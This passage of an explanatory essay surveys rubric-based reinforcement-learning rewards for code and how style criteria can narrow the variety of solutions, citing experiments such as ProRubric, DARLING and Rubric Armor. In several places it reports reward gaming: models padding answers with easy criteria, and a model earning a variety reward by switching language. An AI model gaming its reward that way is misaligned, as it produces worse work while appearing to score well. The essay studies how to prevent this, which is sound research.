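Whether that matters depends on where the function runs. The loop may repeat more than 60 times for a 64-bit number, while the trick always takes a few operations. Users wouldn't notice the difference on a web form, but it could matter in a routine that a program calls billions of times. If the reward also included a speed test worth more than 0.05, the trick would score higher despite the readability criterion. In low-level code, programmers use this trick routinely, so the plain loop might be the unconventional choice.

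A model that has lost a known trick may still be able to invent new methods. But new methods are rare to begin with, and training can reinforce one only if the model writes it at least once. The same penalty of 0.05 would reduce a method's frequency from one program in 1,000 to about one in 12,000. So a criterion that penalizes unfamiliar-looking code could, in theory, prevent a discovery without anyone knowing.

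That argument assumes that the new method has to look strange. Many new algorithms can be written as short functions with sensible names, and a model can explore approaches in its reasoning, which a code-quality criterion may never grade. Penalizing the final program's style would then have little effect on the earlier search.

Variety probably matters more during the search itself. Anthropic reports that an unreleased research version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function. The model tried 650 ideas in its first session, and none worked. In the second, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which explored the problem in much more depth.

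If each different idea has a 1% chance of working and trying variations of it doesn't improve the odds, 650 different ideas would almost certainly include a success, whereas 650 variations on 50 ideas would include one only about 40% of the time. Anthropic's description includes no measure of how different the ideas were. Its emphasis on depth suggests that persistence with a few approaches may have mattered more than having many.

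Models trained with current methods can make discoveries. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any algorithm would need time that grows exponentially with $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent, as a fraction of $n$, shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. An internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

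The algorithm overturned a standard assumption in computer science, so the model's training rewards did not limit it to conventional answers. But we can't tell from this result how code-quality rewards affect discovery unless Anthropic publishes the rewards it used. The model may have had no code-quality reward, or one that made the discovery less likely without preventing it.

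## How can sloppy code be penalised without prescribing one style?

A criterion like "has a docstring" rewards only one way of making code easier for the next person to follow. Clear names or a simpler function might work just as well, and a fair reward would accept any of them. Researchers have tested several ways of making rewards less crude, but mostly on medical advice, maths and chat. No published experiment seems to have combined one of these methods with a code-quality reward and measured how varied the resulting programs were, so the case that they would preserve variety rests on reasoning rather than experiment.

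### Stopping easy criteria from making up for hard ones

The usual rubric reward is a weighted sum, so meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount however hard it is. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the effect on medical answers. With equal weights, reminding a patient to drink water adds as much reward as deciding correctly whether the patient needs emergency care. The reminder is easy for the model, while the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model may not have. A model that gets the decision wrong can make up the lost reward with reminders. Dropping criteria at random, which slowed the collapse of science explanations, does not fix this imbalance because it reduces every criterion's contribution equally.

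The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into between two and five groups before training starts. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is their combined weight. For example, a group might have three equally weighted criteria and 30% of the total weight, and the model might meet each of the two hard ones 20% of the time, independently. Always meeting the easy one, rather than never meeting it, would then add 0.10 to the expected reward under a weighted sum, but 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.012, under the grouped formula.

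Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. A language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with the failure clause, and the training judge gives one verdict per group.

The researchers could detect the faulty incentive without training a model. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how many points the reward changed. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little.

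| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that drops the key advice and mentions one more medical term comes out ahead.

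They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO three times for each reward. The coverage score used detailed criteria like those the model had trained on. The appropriateness score used criteria written by physicians, which were not used in training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
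| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half while coverage rose. The resulting model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric model used 5,300 characters and met both. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

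Giving the whole checklist a single grade worked as well as grouping the criteria. None of the better rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. ProRubric recovers only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. It still adds its group scores together, so extra material still helps, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Two judges who compared the answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric's were better than the untrained model's. The ordinary weighted sum isn't harmful everywhere, since it raised appropriateness by 16 points in writing tasks.

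The paper measures the quality of text, not the variety of code, and its formula could strengthen a style preference when applied to code. In the prime-number rubric, suppose a developer groups the two criteria about correctness and special-casing, with a weight of 1.9, and the two about duplication and docstrings, with a weight of 1.0. Plain trial division without a docstring fails the second group and scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. With a docstring it scores 1.00. The docstring is now worth 0.34 instead of 0.10, because a program without one loses the group's full weight. If all four criteria formed one group, a correct program without a docstring would score zero. Grouping therefore suits requirements that every program must meet, and developers should keep optional conventions out of the groups.

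### Criteria for one repository or one programmer

A generic rubric applies the same list of good habits to every project. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent instead searches the repository and looks at the code around the fault, then writes criteria for that one task. The criteria cover the scope of the edit, the requirements in the issue, the integrity of the tests and codebase, and the behaviour of the code when it runs. A judge then marks each patch against the criteria without running the patch.

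For one task, a model that hadn't seen the repository wrote a rubric that vaguely required a change to whichever file generated the HTML for a certain feature. After searching the code, the agent wrote a rubric that required a change to the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py`. An agent could similarly require a project's own warning helper where one exists and not require docstrings where the project has none. A policy trained on such rubrics should learn to write differently in different repositories, though its patches to any one repository might still look alike.

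That effect on training is an inference, because Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics to select patches, not to train a model. For each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a model wrote 16 patches, and the one with the highest rubric score became its answer. With patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B, this solved 54.2% of the problems, compared with 39.6% for choosing at random and 50.2% for the best alternative they tried. When the same rubric writer saw only the issue description and not the repository, the success rate fell by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder and 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B. Reading the repository therefore helps to identify patches that work, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also helps to identify patches that fit the project's style.

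Local criteria can also be too narrow. Another rubric required the patch to add a `visit_Compare` method to a particular class, which would penalize a patch that fixed the fault elsewhere. When Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, it classed 46% of the failed criteria as unhelpful, often because they were redundant or too specific. Even the patches that the projects had merged tended to lose marks for where they made the change. A reward like this could prescribe a single solution for each task, which is more restrictive than prescribing a house style. Cost is less of an obstacle, since a rubric cost about 25 cents to write and 0.3 cents to apply to each patch.

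In *MPCODER*, Dai, Yao and colleagues (2024) adapt a model to individual programmers. They trained a version of Code Llama on Java programs from a teaching platform, with a small set of parameters to represent each user's habits. Their style score compares how much two programs break each of 24 rules on naming, layout and structure.

| | Style score before → after | Correct on 164 Java problems, before → after |
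|---|---|---|
| 50 users, about 115 programs each | 48.7 → 64.5 | 30.49% → 31.25% |
| 1,121 users, about 31 programs each | 46.3 → 66.2 | 30.49% → 26.18% |

One model can therefore write in many people's styles. With fewer examples per user, matching those styles meant solving about seven fewer problems out of 164. The model learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward for matching each user's style would cause the same drop. Imitation also brings back sloppy code, since some of the habits a model would copy from learners are bound to be sloppy.

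### Rewarding variety among correct answers

A more direct approach is to reward variety by comparing the answers in a group and favouring those that differ from the rest. Forward KL, which kept more of the SQL styles in an earlier experiment, preserves only the methods a model already uses.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* calls its version DARLING. It multiplies the ordinary reward by a variety score:

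$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \text{Norm}\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d(y_i, y_j)\right)$$

A trained classifier sets $d$ to 1 if two answers differ in meaning and to 0 if they don't, and Norm keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose eight programs all pass, six using trial division and two using a sieve, and the classifier looks only at the algorithm. Each sieve program differs from six of the other seven and earns 0.86, while each trial-division program differs from two and earns 0.29. A program that fails its tests earns nothing, even if it differs from all the others.

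When there are two methods, this reward pushes the model towards using each half the time, which could be the wrong target. For example, the sieve uses far more memory than the other method when checking whether a single number is prime.

On a benchmark that counts the different answers a model gives to the same request, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 5.28 before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. In a test of quality, it won 55.2% of comparisons after DARLING and 48.7% after ordinary GRPO. DARLING also improved results in maths, but the paper doesn't test it on code.

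The measure of variety has to be hard to fake. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a count of unusual word sequences, in maths the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. In code, a measure like that would reward odd comments and variable names.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, leave the reward alone and change the advantage. A judge sorts the answers to each problem by strategy, ignoring differences in names and wording. If $f_i$ answers use the same strategy as answer $i$, including that answer, its advantage is

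$$A_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}} \times \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. Suppose five of eight programs pass with trial division, one passes with a sieve and two fail. GRPO would normally give each passing program an advantage of +0.58. With $\alpha = 1$, the sieve keeps its +0.58 and each trial-division program gets +0.12.

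In maths, physics and medicine, models trained this way generally benefited more from extra attempts, but Hu and colleagues did not train any models on code. Averaged over budgets of up to 64 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B solved 16.0% of problems from a maths competition with this training, compared with 11.6% after ordinary GRPO and 13.1% before training.

Combining their method with a style bonus could still penalise an unusual solution. Suppose all eight programs in a group pass, seven use trial division and have docstrings, and the eighth is a sieve without one. With even a tiny docstring bonus, GRPO gives the sieve an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. The weighting cuts the seven to +0.05 each but leaves the sieve at −2.65 because its strategy is rare. The weighting can therefore protect an unusual method only when that method's programs score above the group's average. With a bonus of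 0.05, DARLING would do better, giving the sieve a reward of 1.00 and each of the others 0.15.

The best evidence on code comes from *Beyond pass@k*, which adds a variety term to the reward, based on the plagiarism detector JPlag. A program earns credit if its group of programs would be more repetitive without it. *Beyond pass@k* trained three models on three sets of programming problems and compared each trained model with its starting point, prompt by prompt. It also tested a reward that gives a program credit only if the group would have no successful program without it.

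| Reward | Prompts where variety rose | Prompts where variety fell | Average change in the share of programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 36.1% | 57.2% | +9.5 points |
| At least one success in the group | 66.9% | 32.4% | +4.5 points |
| Tests plus variety | 77.4% | 22.6% | +16.4 points |

Rewarding variety as well as passing tests made the models more accurate, on average, than rewarding passing tests alone. The second row shows that variety can also increase without anyone measuring it, if extra copies of a successful program earn no reward.

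Maintainers may not like the resulting code. In the most striking result, Qwen3-8B's variety score on short Python problems rose from 0.305 to 0.927, meaning the average pair of programs had a JPlag similarity of only 0.07. Few short problems have that many sensible algorithms, so much of the variety is probably structural, and some of the structures may be strange. The experiment had no quality reward that might have discouraged strange structures. *RTLSeek* (2026) applies a similar idea to hardware designs, rewarding differences in control logic and in how a design is divided into modules.

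A developer could combine a variety term with a quality score so that each restrains the other. This seems sensible but untested, and it would require a judge or detector to compare every program in a group with the others at every training step.

### Using quality only to break ties

Another option is to let quality count only among programs that pass. *CorrGRPO* (2026) does this with speed. If a program takes time $t$ and a reference solution takes $t_{\text{ref}}$, its speed reward is

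$$R_{\text{speed}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes all tests}] \times \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_{\text{ref}}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

A correct program that takes 60% of the reference time earns 0.4, while an incorrect one earns nothing for speed. By contrast, Robeyns and Aitchison's reward could give a higher score to a program that failed every test but had no quality faults than to a working one. If quality counted only for programs that passed every test, the failing program's score would fall from 0.70 to the 0.20 it earned for using the right format.

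The protection depends on the quality of the tests. In one of Kadam's experiments, models revised their programs in response to an analyser's warnings, and each revision was checked against the public tests. Scores still fell by up to 9.94 points on a benchmark with additional hidden tests. Kadam found no clear loss on contest problems published after the models' training, and suspects that the older benchmark had leaked into their training data.

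Breaking ties this way does not protect variety in a group where every program passes. That would also require a ceiling on the reward, so that every passing program with no serious fault gets the same amount. Once all the programs in a group reached the ceiling, the reward would stop favouring one style over another. It would also stop training the model to turn acceptable code into good code, though developers who want that improvement could use best-of-$n$ selection instead. Experiments have tested the tie-breaking rule for speed, but the ceiling is still untested.

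### Naming faults instead of virtues

A penalty leaves room for different styles only if programs in many styles can avoid it. A quality reward with a ceiling needs a list of serious faults, and rephrasing virtues as faults isn't enough. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so taking 0.1 from every program without a docstring gives the same advantages as adding 0.1 to every program with one.

Take the rubric line "uses helper functions and docstrings". Programmers use helpers largely so that they can change a rule in one place, and docstrings so that a reader can find out what the code does. The line could name those two failures instead:

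> The code fails if changing one rule would require the same edit in two or more places, or if a reader could not tell what it does from the code and its comments.

This program is correct and satisfies the old line completely:

```python
def check_one(n):
    """Check a number that leaves 1 when divided by 4."""
    d = 3
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d += 2
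    return True

def check_three(n):
    """Check a number that leaves 3 when divided by 4."""
    d = 3
    while d * d <= n:
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
        d += 2
    return True

def is_prime(n):
    """Return True if n is prime."""
    if n < 3:
        return n == 2
    if n % 4 == 1:
        return check_one(n)
    if n % 4 == 3:
        return check_three(n)
    return False
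```

The two helpers contain the same loop for no reason, so anyone speeding up the search would have to edit both. The table compares this program with the earlier ones under each version of the line.

| Program | Old line | Rewritten line |
|---|---|---|
| Plain trial division | Fails | Passes |
| Trial division with a docstring and comments | Fails (no helper) | Passes |
| Trial division with a helper | Fails (no docstring) | Passes |
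| Sieve | Fails | Passes |
| Two helpers with the same loop | Passes | Fails |
| Lookup of 2, 7 and 13 | Fails | Passes |

The four sound programs now earn the same reward. In the $\exp(d/\beta)$ formula, $d$ is zero for each pair of them, so this criterion doesn't push the model toward any one of their styles. It can't be used alone, because tests or another criterion still have to catch the lookup in the last row.

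The rewritten line is also harder to apply. An analyser can detect a missing docstring with certainty, but a judge has to decide what a reader could follow, and its own preferences can again affect the score. Suppose this line has a weight of 0.7 out of 2.9, and the judge wrongly fails sieves 10 percentage points more often than trial-division programs. Sieves would then receive 0.024 less reward on average. At $\beta = 0.02$, that would lower the sieve's share from 30% to about 11%.

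The evidence for rubrics that name faults comes from text, not code. Mahmoud and colleagues' model wrote longer answers with more errors when trained on rubrics that mostly reward an answer for including things. When ProRubric was tested on edited answers, recommending a needless test lowered the score far more under the full method, which includes the failure clauses, than under grouping alone. However, removing most of those clauses lowered appropriateness after training only from 36.8 to 34.5, a gap no bigger than the variation between runs. Nobody has tested whether code stays more varied when a rubric lists faults instead of virtues.

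### Repairing a rubric before training

A developer can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before a policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with several language-model agents. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

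In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, so the answer got full marks until the repair added a check on the extra claim.

The researchers tested whether the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. Averaged over nine sets of comparisons, the repaired rubrics did so 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for unrepaired rubrics and 73.97% for the best rival method. The gains on the two sets about code were smaller, from 69.18% to 72.60% and from 69.03% to 71.71%. The researchers then trained three models on about 2,000 chat prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. These results are evidence that repair improves a reward, but the training experiments didn't test code or measure variety.

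The attacker has to write an actual bad answer. When it only described possible defects, the average fell to 71.69%, and on one set of chat comparisons the repaired rubrics did worse than the originals (69.08% against 74.67%). *Rubric Armor* suggests that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalize valid answers. In code, that could mean a new rule against a harmless style. Each rubric also takes many model calls to produce, and if the judge wrongly confirms a defect, that mistake can end up in the final criteria.

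These attacks test only for bad answers that score too high. A rubric that requires docstrings could pass every round, because its fault is that it scores good programs too low. To find that fault, the attacker would have to write a sound program in an unusual style and check whether it lost marks. FrontierCode's task writers did something similar by hand when they tried a valid solution different from their own. An automated version seems feasible but is untested.

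Another repair method could end up rewarding one style of code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a language model two excellent answers and ask it to add rubric criteria that tell them apart. They argue that errors in ranking the best answers do the most damage in training, and their results support the method for text. On health questions, a model trained on the refined rubrics beat a stronger model's answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a model trained on the initial rubrics. But when two excellent programs differ only in style, any criterion that tells them apart has to be about style, so a version of the method for code would need to allow ties.

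A check that takes less compute would adapt the edits from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. A developer could take a few hundred sound programs, add a redundant docstring to each, move a few lines into a helper or swap one suitable algorithm for another, and measure how the reward changes. The check needs no training, only a few judge calls per program. If adding a redundant docstring consistently raises the reward by more than renaming a variable does, the rubric still rewards that style.
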